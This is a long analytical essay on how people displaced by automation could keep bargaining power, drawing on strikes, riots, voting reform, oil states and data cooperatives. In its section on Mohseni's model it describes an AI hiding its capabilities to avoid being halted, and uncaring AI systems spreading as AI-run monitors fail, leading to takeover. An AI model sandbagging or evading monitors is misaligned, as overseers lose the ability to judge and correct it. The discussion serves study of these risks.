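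Argentina's barter clubs show the limits of a separate economy that can't supply its own basic goods. As the economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, people who had lost their jobs or could not reach their bank deposits began trading food, clothes, haircuts and repairs at local markets, using a homemade currency called the *crédito*. By some estimates, 2.5 million people took part. But flour, cooking oil and many other staples came from businesses that wanted pesos, so the clubs had too little food, though members had plenty of secondhand clothes to offer. Organizers also issued too many créditos, and forgers printed more. Most of the clubs failed within months, before the national economy had fully recovered.

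The Amish show that a separate community can last for generations inside a much richer economy, as long as outsiders keep buying what it makes. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, in religious communities that limit their use of modern technology, and their numbers have been doubling about every 20 years. They own farms and workshops, help one another pay for medical care and teach children the skills they will need. But they buy land at market prices, and as it has become more expensive, many have left farming for carpentry, construction and small businesses that sell to outsiders. Some people might still pay extra for handmade furniture when machines could make it, but it is hard to say how many customers there would be if every displaced worker were offering it.

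The size of the community also matters. Restrepo's proof compares the zone with the whole pre-AI economy and assumes that a smaller group with the same mix of skills and equipment could produce as much per person. A village could not, because modern medicine, for example, needs chemical plants, specialist surgeons and scanner factories that only a large population can support. A country-sized zone with its own land, mines, power plants and ports might come close to the pre-AI baseline, but a village would be much closer to the Russian garden.

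### Could technology make independence easier?

Technology might help displaced people support themselves where land alone did not. Commoners had to do everything by hand and learn how from their neighbors. Displaced workers might have solar panels, robots to dig and make repairs, and AI models that give better advice on plant diseases than any villager could.

AI models are the easiest of these to get. Developers release some of them for anyone to download, and copying one costs almost nothing. Once a household has a copy, the developer cannot take it back or raise the price. The model could help with farming, repairs, legal forms and some medical problems. The household would still need a computer and electricity to run it, and the model could advise on when to take antibiotics but not supply them. An old copy would also fall behind the models that companies use, though this matters little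 if the household wants to grow its own food rather than compete with those companies.

Solar power needs more money but little space. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. In a reasonably sunny place, 7.5 kilowatts of panels can produce that much, and they cover about 40 square meters, less than the area of many roofs. Batteries can supply power overnight, though a northern winter is harder. Panels cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010 and last 25 years or more. For electricity, at least, a household can already be more independent than a commoner who had to cut turf for fuel on someone else's land.

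Gardening took 860 hours a year, so a robot that did the digging and weeding might have been what the Russian gardeners wanted most. Robots are also getting cheaper. In July 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid robot for $5,900, but that is not the price of a robot that can reliably run a farm, which would also need repairs and spare parts. People who have lost their jobs have plenty of time, though, and the poorest Russian households lacked the cash to rent a plot, travel to it and buy seed. A labor-saving robot does not solve this unless people without wages can afford it or bought it while they were still earning.

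Cheap energy could eventually replace much of the cropland people need, because plants can grow indoors under electric lights. A person eats food containing about 1,060 kilowatt-hours of energy a year. If 2 percent of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is optimistic for current methods, feeding one person would take 53,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Solar panels generating that much would cover about 190 square meters, compared with 1,300 square meters of cropland for a vegetarian diet, and they could stand on ground where nothing grows.

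Growing food indoors under solar-powered lamps makes no financial sense at present. The roughly 38 kilowatts of panels needed per person would cost around $38,000 at a dollar a watt, not counting the lamps and building, while the equivalent cropland costs less than $2,000 at average American prices. But if robots made panels and buildings twenty times cheaper, or if demand from machines made farmland twenty times more expensive, indoor farming would cost about the same as a field. People who expect technology to free us from needing farmland are assuming that equipment will get cheaper faster than the energy and sites it uses get more expensive. A household would still need a site for its panels that nobody could seize or tax beyond its means.

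Sharing equipment could lower the cost per family much sooner. If a set of farm robots, a workshop and a large battery cost $100,000, one family without wages could not buy them, but twenty families would need $5,000 each. The families would then have to agree on who uses the equipment at harvest, who pays for repairs and what happens when someone breaks the rules, but English villages solved similar problems when they shared a bull.

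## When is the threat to stop working credible?

People who don't own enough land and machines to live independently have to bargain with those who do, and a strike is the most familiar way to get better terms. Whether the threat to strike is credible depends on how long workers can go without pay and how much their absence costs the employer. Suppose a raise would cost a company $100 million and a strike would cost it $10 million a day. After ten days the strike has cost as much as the raise, so workers who can go a month without pay have a credible threat. If machines can keep 80 percent of production going, the strike costs only $2 million a day and takes 50 days to cost as much as the raise, so the company can outlast those workers.

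In August 1983, about 675,000 US telephone workers went on strike for three weeks. Automatic switches kept connecting most calls and managers filled in for operators, so many customers barely noticed.

### How the option to automate holds down wages

An employer can benefit from a machine without installing it. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models a firm with an unfilled job. The cost of a robot to do the job varies at random each quarter. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys the robot and withdraws the job. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, and if it fails to hire one, it may automate the job later. The option to automate later makes an unfilled job more valuable to the firm, so the firm loses less when an applicant turns down its offer.

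In Nash's formula, the option to use a robot raises π, the owner's income without a deal. Suppose a job produces 100, the applicant could get 40 elsewhere, and the firm would make 20 if it failed to hire. With equal bargaining power, the wage is 60. Suppose there is also an even chance that a firm that failed to hire could use a robot worth 50 after costs. The firm would then make 35 on average without the applicant, and the wage falls to 52.50, even if the firm never buys a robot.

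Workers can usually demand more in a boom, when employers compete for them. But in Leduc and Liu's model, booms also make robots more profitable, so the threat of automation grows and limits what workers can demand. Firms also create more jobs, because they know a robot might fill a position if no applicant does. The model can therefore explain why US wages grew slowly in the late 2010s even though unemployment was very low.

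Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), which is their summary of an early version, reports that the labor share fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. If automation had stayed at its long-run average, the share would have fallen only to about 59.5 percent, so automation explains around half of the decline.

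Another of Leduc and Liu's estimates changed greatly between versions of their paper. The number of vacancies per unemployed person varies about 40 times as much as wages do. Removing the automation channel lowered that multiple to about 9 in the 2020 draft, a drop of more than three quarters, but the drop was only 36 percent in the 2023 version. The published article, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), still concludes that the threat of automation weakens workers, but the size of the effect depends on how economists build the model.

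Studies of actual wages also find an effect. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found that Americans in jobs that are easier to automate earn less, even where employers have not automated them, and that the effect is larger where unions are more common. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found that industrial robots gave German employers more power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. These results do not necessarily conflict, because union members often earn more than they could elsewhere and so have more to lose from a threat, while a strong union may be able to stop an employer from acting on it. Arnoud's comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because jobs that are easy to automate differ from other jobs in many ways.

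### Dockworkers, screenwriters and car workers

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. These ports handle around half of the country's container trade, and shippers had no other way to unload so much cargo. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the strike could cost the economy up to $4.5 billion a day. It ended after three days, when employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years.

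The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. The contract runs until September 2030 and bans port equipment that works without any human operator. Employers can add semi-automated cranes, but only with protections for dockworkers' jobs. The union had so much leverage partly because an automated terminal takes years to build, and employers could not have built one in time to unload ships during a strike. The prospect of one may still hold down wages for years before it opens.

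Hollywood's screenwriters had to hold out much longer. About 11,500 of them struck for 148 days in 2023. Withholding new scripts took late-night shows off the air at once, but the studios had a stock of finished scripts and films. Waiting even saved money at first, and Warner Bros. Discovery reported that lower production spending during the strike had added more than $100 million to its cash flow in one quarter. Pressure on the studios grew as they used up their stock, and from July an actors' strike shut down most of the remaining filming. AI could not yet write scripts good enough to replace the missing ones.

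Under the writers' contract, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI. The contract set minimum staffing for many television shows but could not make studios order more shows. Television writing jobs fell by about 40 percent in the 2023–24 season, mainly because of the strikes and cuts in the number of series.

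An important dispute in 2026 was at Hyundai in South Korea. The company owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use Atlas at its plant in Georgia from 2028 and later at other sites. In January, the union said the company could not deploy "a single robot" without its agreement (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026). Partial strikes began in July. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) called them the first in the car industry to address humanoid robots, though the union also wanted higher pay and a later retirement age.

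The strikes totaled 60 hours and included the first full-day walkout in a decade. Industry estimates in The Investor put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales. Robots could not make up for the lost production because the first ones were not due for another two years.

The union won more on pay than on robots. Hyundai increased the bonus and raised its offer on monthly base pay from 89,000 won to 100,000, although the union had asked for 149,600. On robots, the company agreed only to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). It also promised to share its technology plans and hire 500 production workers by 2028, equal to just over 1 percent of the union's membership. The union accepted that robots were essential to Hyundai's future.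 Members approved the deal with 62 percent of the vote, as Choi (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*.

Hyundai's union could stop the company's factories, but that was not enough to win a veto over robots. A bonus costs Hyundai money once, while a veto could have limited its production methods for decades, so the company had good reason to endure a longer strike over the veto than over a bonus. Workers whose jobs were not yet in danger had less reason to sustain a long strike.

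### Why partial automation can strengthen some workers

Automation can give more power to the workers who remain. Suppose a port employs 100 people, and a strike costs it $500,000 a day, or $5,000 per striker. Machines then replace 90 of them, but the port still cannot operate without the other ten. A strike by those ten still costs the port $500,000 a day, which is now $50,000 per striker, and the union needs only a tenth as much money to support the strikers.

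Shipping containers also let ports move the same cargo with far fewer people, but those who remained could hold up huge, expensive ships. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in machinery in exchange for protection from layoffs and about $29 million, much of it for early retirement. The union negotiated this while employers still needed its cooperation to introduce the machines.

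Growing demand can also make a strike more expensive for an employer, which loses more from each day of lost production when many customers are waiting. *UAW and Deere are set to clash amid AI sales boom* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AI boom was lifting sales of the kind of equipment Deere makes when United Auto Workers members rejected a contract with the company in August 2026.

But the ten port workers' advantage may not last. An employer can more easily train managers to fill in for ten people than for a hundred, and the more those ten demand, the more it gains from automating their jobs too. The other 90 have no work to withhold. Many office workers may also lose their jobs without ever having had a union. An opinion article in The New Republic argues that AI is replacing workers such as programmers and paralegals too quickly for them to organize, and that they lack the shared workplace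 and identity that helped factory workers organize.

### How far has the US labor share fallen?

If employers have gained bargaining power, the gain might show up in the labor share. The U.S. labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

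Most of the decline in the labor share came before modern AI. The share has fallen by about ten percentage points since 2000, about seven of them by 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the recent decline came mainly from older automation, cost cutting and investment. Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay, and AI could have contributed to the drop of about three points since 2018.

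Economists also disagree about how much technology contributed to the fall in the labor share. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology, globalization and the decline of manufacturing reduced it mainly by making it more costly for workers to lose their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that favors stronger unions, blames government policies that shifted power to employers and thinks technology contributed little. So even if a fall in the labor share reflects weaker bargaining power, it doesn't show that machines weakened it.

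### Bargaining with AI that needs people less and less

In a strike over automation, workers face a company run by people. Mohseni examines what would happen if the other side were AI systems with goals of their own. The model covers all people and all AI systems, but people's leverage comes from the same sources as in a strike.

People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes the resources that people keep more productive, so people need only part of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. If AI triples productivity, they need a third. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only because it would produce less without them or because they could harm it. It will agree to leave them above their pre-AI baseline only if:

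x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources people need, and θ is the fraction of the AI's output that it could produce without people. The variable γ is the damage people could do if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI can produce. The table applies this condition with x = 1/3.

| Situation | Output AI would lose without people | Damage people could do | Total leverage | Is it more than 33%? |
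|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people for half its output | 50% | none | 50% | Yes |
| AI needs people less, but they can do damage | 20% | 15% | 35% | Yes, barely |
| AI's output grows tenfold, the damage does not | 20% | 1.5% | 21.5% | No |
| AI no longer needs people | none | 1.5% | 1.5% | No |

More capable AI does not automatically reduce people's leverage. If AI's output grows tenfold but half of it would still be lost if people stopped working, they have as much leverage as before. They lose leverage when AI can produce as much without them, or when the harm they can do becomes small compared with what AI produces.

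Even with enough leverage, people may get a poor deal. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62 percent of them, a deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but when the AI did not care about people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the range of values Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

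People who can replace one another gain little from being needed, even if the AI could not run without them, because they underbid each other unless they bargain together, as a union does. Competition among AI systems for human help can raise people's pay, but never above the value they add.

In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of people control an input that AI needs, such as computer chips. They stay above their baseline until AI can produce about 92 percent of its output without people. Everyone else is in danger by the time AI can produce half of its output without people, unless AI cares about them a lot. Most of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. When Mohseni gave them the same advantages as the small group, they were safe at the halfway point too.

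### Promises that are hard to keep

People could try to secure good terms while AI still needs them, but a side that is growing stronger will later have a reason to break its promises. Suppose people and AI each get 50 now, and letting AI become more capable would raise the total to 1,000. The AI could promise people 100 of this, but once it no longer needed them, it would do better to give them 10. If people expect this and can still halt its development, they will halt it to keep their 50, and both sides will miss out on the gains.

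People can be more likely to halt AI development at a loss to both sides when the AI cares about them moderately than when it doesn't care at all. In one of Mohseni's examples, they do so in 65 percent of cases when the AI has no concern for them and in 86 percent when it has moderate concern. Moderate concern gives people a better deal now, so they have more to lose later. These halts end only when the AI cares almost entirely about people's welfare.

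Labor contracts have a milder version of this problem. A court can enforce the dockworkers' ban on automated equipment until 2030, but after that employers can demand new terms, and they may have better machines by then. A promise from AI would need an enforcer that the AI could not later outwit or overpower.

People would also need to know when they were about to lose their leverage. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has a reason to appear less capable than it is, even if it cares about them. They would then learn little from testing its abilities. Employers can have a similar reason to hide how close they are to replacing their workers, so Hyundai's promise to share its plans may have some value.

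### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. For this to happen, robots would have to do the physical work of making chips, running power plants and repairing other robots. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on people.

The assumption that people's ability to do damage will shrink is less secure. Burning down one warehouse matters less in a larger economy, but cutting off a data center's electricity stops all of its output, however valuable that output has become. People who control such a bottleneck could keep their leverage as AI grows, until data centers have another source of electricity.

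AI must also want something that people have. If it could get everything it needed elsewhere, people could refuse a deal and live as they did before. Mohseni replies that AI could still harm people by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. But higher prices do not hurt people who already own enough of these. The danger to owners is that AI, or the people who control it, might take their property without paying.

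Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much weight the AI gives to their welfare compared with its own goal. Mohseni concludes that the minimum weight required to meet people's needs approaches 100 percent as AI becomes more capable. When people need a third of the resources, this minimum is about 35 percent at a capability of 1, 98 percent at 100, and 99.8 percent at 1,000. The trend holds whatever units are used, though the exact figures change.

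This conclusion requires AI to have insatiable goals, meaning that the value of extra resources to it, relative to their value to people, grows without limit. An AI trying to make as many computer chips as possible would have such goals, but one trying to run a hospital well might not. When Mohseni dropped the assumption, the typical weight required in the cases least favorable to people fell from 98 percent to 51 percent, and it never reached 90 percent. The required weight also stays below 100 percent if technology makes people's resources more productive as fast as AI's capability grows. An AI with limited goals would still need some concern for people if they wanted the power to correct it, since correction could interfere with its goals.

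Competition could weaken AI systems' concern for people over time. Suppose AI systems multiply faster when they keep more resources, and a caring system leaves people 10 percent of its resources while an uncaring one leaves nothing. If monitors catch uncaring systems half the time and take 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 15 percent, and caring systems multiply faster. If monitors catch them only 30 percent of the time, the penalty is 9 percent, and uncaring systems multiply faster. When the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection gets worse as uncaring systems spread. In the first case, uncaring systems would then take over if they ever exceeded a third of the population. This result assumes that developers let uncaring systems multiply, but developers could choose to copy only systems that treat people well.

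If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, everyone else is bargaining with whoever controls it. The weight in Mohseni's model then measures how much those controllers care about everyone else. Their personal wants may be easier to satisfy than an insatiable AI's, but companies or governments competing for power could still use almost any amount of land and energy.

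## What leverage do people have besides their labor?

People whose work nobody needs gain nothing by striking, but they can still vote, riot, stop buying things or refuse to supply data. Voters can remove politicians from office, and rioters can destroy property or bring down a government. Boycotts reduce companies' sales, and refusing to supply data hurts companies that want it to train AI. Automation would weaken some of these threats much more than others.

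### Why elites let other people vote

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Over the next century Parliament extended the vote to nearly all adults, even though existing voters could expect new voters to tax them more. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution was the main reason. The elite could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue.

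In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that only occasionally has a chance to revolt. When that chance comes, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor, but it will stop paying once the danger passes. Suppose a poor person lives on 10 a year without these payments and 16 with them. A revolution would destroy part of the economy but leave each poor person with 14 a year from then on. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of five, the payments raise their average income only to 11.2, so they are better off revolting while they can. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because the poor majority will then vote for payments that give each poor person 16 every year.

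If the poor can threaten revolt in four years out of five, the payments raise their average income to 14.8, and the elite can keep power by continuing to pay. A group that is always ready to revolt may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform in 1831, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Changing values and rivalry between parties probably also contributed to the reform, as Acemoglu and Robinson accept. Votes do not always bring redistribution. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues point out in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* that the rich may capture a democracy, or that it may mainly serve the middle class.

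The right to vote can outlast the threat that won it, so it is especially valuable to people who expect to lose their other leverage. But the model assumes that the right is permanent, and governments have taken it away. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, even though white landowners there still depended on Black workers.

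Automation does not take away anyone's vote, but it could make elections easier to ignore or cancel if machines replaced the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part.

### The Swing riots of 1830

English farm laborers had no vote in 1830, and many were losing their winter work to threshing machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five. Starting in Kent in August 1830, laborers smashed the machines and set fire to farm property. These attacks became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name on the laborers' threatening letters. There were more than 3,000 incidents before the army restored order.

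Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without. The machines might not have caused this difference, so they also looked at soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soil. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but no more unrest than other parishes before then.

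From these soil differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine caused more than six riots, over 16 times as many as a simple comparison of parishes implies. Part of the gap exists because the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each one caused.

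The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. This fits the idea that people are more likely to fight a machine when they have nothing else to live on, and full automation would remove the option of finding work in a nearby town.

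### What did the rioters win?

The riots took place between two general elections. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved a bill for electoral reform by 302 votes to 301, and the election that followed was effectively a referendum on it. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the results in 244 English constituencies. Parties that favored reform won 56.6 percent of the seats in the average constituency, up from 42.9 percent in 1830, and they gained more where more riots had occurred within 10 kilometers. Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect. In the 1830 election, the areas that later had riots had not favored reform more than other areas.

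Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate is that the riots raised the reformers' share by 5.2 percentage points. They describe this as about half of the total increase, though it is closer to two fifths. Their other methods give estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these larger estimates are misleading because they ignore that the riots' effect varied from place to place. Saiegh also finds no good historical evidence that fear of revolution drove people to vote for reform.

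Property owners may have wanted better policing instead. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that many of them had opposed a professional police force because the king might control it. Electoral reform gave taxpayers' representatives more control over the government, which made a police force safer to create. Towns with riots nearby later spent about 35 percent more per person on police than other towns, though the difference is only weakly significant.

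The rioters themselves won little. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more property owners but not to farm laborers, and two years later the new Parliament cut poor relief. The riots may have delayed the adoption of machines. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that new technology spread more slowly for decades in areas that had riots, but the published article does not include this result.

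Threats of revolution have led to reform elsewhere. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report evidence of this from nineteenth-century Europe and from Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But the Swing riots show that the people who take the risks may not be the ones who benefit.

Unrest is a weaker threat when a government can put it down easily. In 1827 the British government disbanded more than 21,000 of its part-time cavalry, leaving about 8,000, so local officials had few men to send when the riots began. A government with automated police would not have this problem, nor would it have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Rioters could still do great damage if they reached a power line or a data center, but cameras and drones could make those harder to reach.

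### Would governments neglect people they do not need?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to pay for schools. It needs people to serve as soldiers and police, so it cannot treat them or their families too badly. The officials and judges who apply the law can use discretion when a rule would be cruel. If AI did all this work and generated most of the tax revenue, these reasons to treat people well would weaken, even if elections continued.

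Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Governments that insisted on keeping people in important jobs could fall behind rival countries that did not. In this account, people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power.

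Being needed has not always protected people. Caribbean planters needed workers and used the courts and police to keep them on the plantations. Governments and employers have had more reason to treat people well when those people could leave, organize or fight back. Automation would still remove a source of leverage, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies best to places where people could use that leverage.

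*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. An oil-rich government can fund itself without taxing its citizens much, so it gains less from educating them or helping them start businesses. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and army.

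Oil states have treated their people very differently, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had one autocratic ruler throughout and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich autocrats share more when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's government had fought a long rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s.

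This makes the comparison more worrying for a world with automated police. Omanis had no vote and the government needed little tax from them, yet they did well, probably because they could endanger it. Drago and Laine think AI would help governments detect and defeat such threats. If they are right, a government that had shared its income out of fear could stop sharing it.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

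Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than others with similar incomes. But these countries may have differed in other ways before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic.

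Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI revenue would be most dangerous when it went directly to the government or to a few people who controlled it.

A country's institutions before it finds oil also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The evidence that oil harms weaker democracies is mixed, however.

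### Norway, pensioners and the law

Norway is the best-known example of an oil state that serves its people well. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it put much of the oil income into a national fund. Drago and Laine value the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Many rich countries would enter full automation with similar institutions.

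But only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and many belong to unions. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but its government has always needed its people's work.

Pensioners are closer to the situation displaced workers would face. Most produce nothing for sale and cannot go on strike, yet they receive some of the largest payments governments make. They also vote at high rates. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 or older voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the national pension program, into private accounts, but the plan was so unpopular that Congress never voted on it.

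Pensioners have allies that displaced workers might lack. Younger people support pensions partly because they expect to receive them, and because they might otherwise have to support their parents. Many voters think retired people have earned their pensions by working. If nearly everyone were out of work, displaced people would need fewer allies to win an election, but they would depend on the owners of AI for almost all tax revenue. Greece shows what can happen when the money comes from people who do not answer to the voters. After 2010, its foreign lenders demanded spending cuts in exchange for loans, and the government repeatedly cut pensions despite protests.

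Law and custom can also protect people who have little economic power, as they did the Highland crofters after 1886. Judges and officials often follow rules out of habit or conviction, and if a government breaks one promise, people may not trust the next. But the law protects only the claims it recognizes, and many English villagers who used the common by custom received nothing when it was enclosed. For the same reason, a legal claim to a share of AI income would be safer than a tradition of generous benefits.

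People may also resist before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster with little opposition. People have organized against technologies they feared, and the expectation of powerful AI could be enough to start a major political conflict. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of a smooth decline, though it does not show that the opposition would win. Its chances would be better while employers and governments still needed people.

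### Do owners need customers?

People often argue that the owners of machines would hurt themselves by letting everyone else become poor, because nobody would be left to buy what the machines made. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. A supermarket chain would lose business if its customers had no income.

The argument fails for owners as a group. Imagine an island where ten families own machines that can make 100 units of goods a year, and everyone else has no income. If the families give the others enough money to buy 60 units, they get all the money back when they sell the goods, but they have in effect given away 60 units and have only 40 left for themselves. They would have more if they kept the money and used the machines to build themselves houses, yachts or more machines.

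An economy can produce for its owners alone, as Ricardo reasoned. Drago and Laine expect companies to trade energy, land, computer chips and robots with one another, while cafés and other businesses that serve ordinary people close. Highland landlords could sell wool to mills farther south, so they did not need their former tenants as customers either.

Owners also do not have to consume everything themselves. They can invest, and governments can buy weapons or rockets. In China, households buy only about 40 percent of what the economy produces, and investment takes up much of the rest.

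Mass markets do benefit owners in one way, by spreading the cost of developing new products. A drug that costs $1 billion to develop works out to $1 each for a billion buyers, but $100 million each for ten families. However, the other buyers can share this cost only if they have income that did not come from the owners. AI could also make developing products much cheaper, which would reduce the benefit.

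The argument works better for the transition to full automation. Many businesses that sell to ordinary people can't easily put their equipment to other uses. A bakery can't use its ovens to make rockets, for example. The owners of these businesses would lose money if wages collapsed quickly, so they would have reason to support cash payments to the public, especially if taxes on other companies funded them. A sudden fall in spending could also cause a recession that hurt nearly all owners. A government could respond by giving people money, but it could instead buy more weapons or data centers.

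Spending is a weak substitute for labor as a source of leverage, because most people earn the money they spend by working. Under full automation, people with land, shares or a secure pension could still join a boycott, but those without an income would have no spending to withhold.

### Could people bargain over their data?

AI developers train their models on text, pictures and other records people have made. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organizations to negotiate over this data. These organizations could demand payment, limit how companies use the data or require them to report on it.

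People have little power if they negotiate separately, because information costs almost nothing to copy and competition pushes its price toward zero. A hundred mechanics who could each describe how to repair a pump would underbid one another unless they bargained together. But competitors who agree on a price may be breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify when such agreements are legal.

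The organizations would also have to keep developers from getting the data some other way. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train AI on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Websites can often sell what their users write without paying those users. In 2024 Reddit, a discussion site, reportedly agreed to let Google use its posts for about $60 million a year. Reddit had around 73 million daily users at the time, so the fee came to less than a dollar a year per daily user. No one could live on one licensing fee of that size, though other data may be worth far more.

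Withholding data also hurts a developer slowly. Models already trained on people's writing keep working, much as Hollywood studios kept releasing finished films while screenwriters were on strike. The loss comes later, if the next model is worse than it would have been or lacks information about recent events.

Vincent and colleagues assume that AI will continue to need a steady supply of new information from people. In some areas it already needs less. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. Models can practice mathematics and programming in a similar way, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program works. As computers become able to check more kinds of work, threatening to withhold human examples will give people less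 leverage.

People may keep some leverage from facts that only they can supply, such as how they feel after taking a drug or what they want to buy. But companies pay for information about customers because they hope to sell them something, so the tastes of people with no money would be worth little. Robots and sensors could also collect much of what people now report about the physical world.

Data organizations would therefore have the most power while developers still lacked the information they wanted. Developers could stop paying a yearly fee once their next model no longer needed work from an organization's members. Payment in company shares would last longer, if the members kept the shares and the law continued to protect them.

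## Which policies would give people an outside option after automation?

Company shares can support a person without a job, but most people own few or none. Governments could pay everyone a regular income, or give them land, shares or a claim on computing power. Such a policy gives people an outside option if it provides enough to live on and the other side of the bargain cannot take it away. It also has to become law while workers still have the leverage to win it. Most of these policies would take something from people who already own land or companies, so the case for them starts with what owners owe everyone else.

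### Do owners owe everyone else a share?

The English philosopher John Locke published the best-known defense of private land in 1689. He argued that people own their labor, so they can claim unowned land by working it, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Little good land in England was unclaimed by then, but Locke answered that private farming produced so much more than wild land that even people who owned no land gained. He wrote that a king with a vast territory in America "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day-labourer in England."

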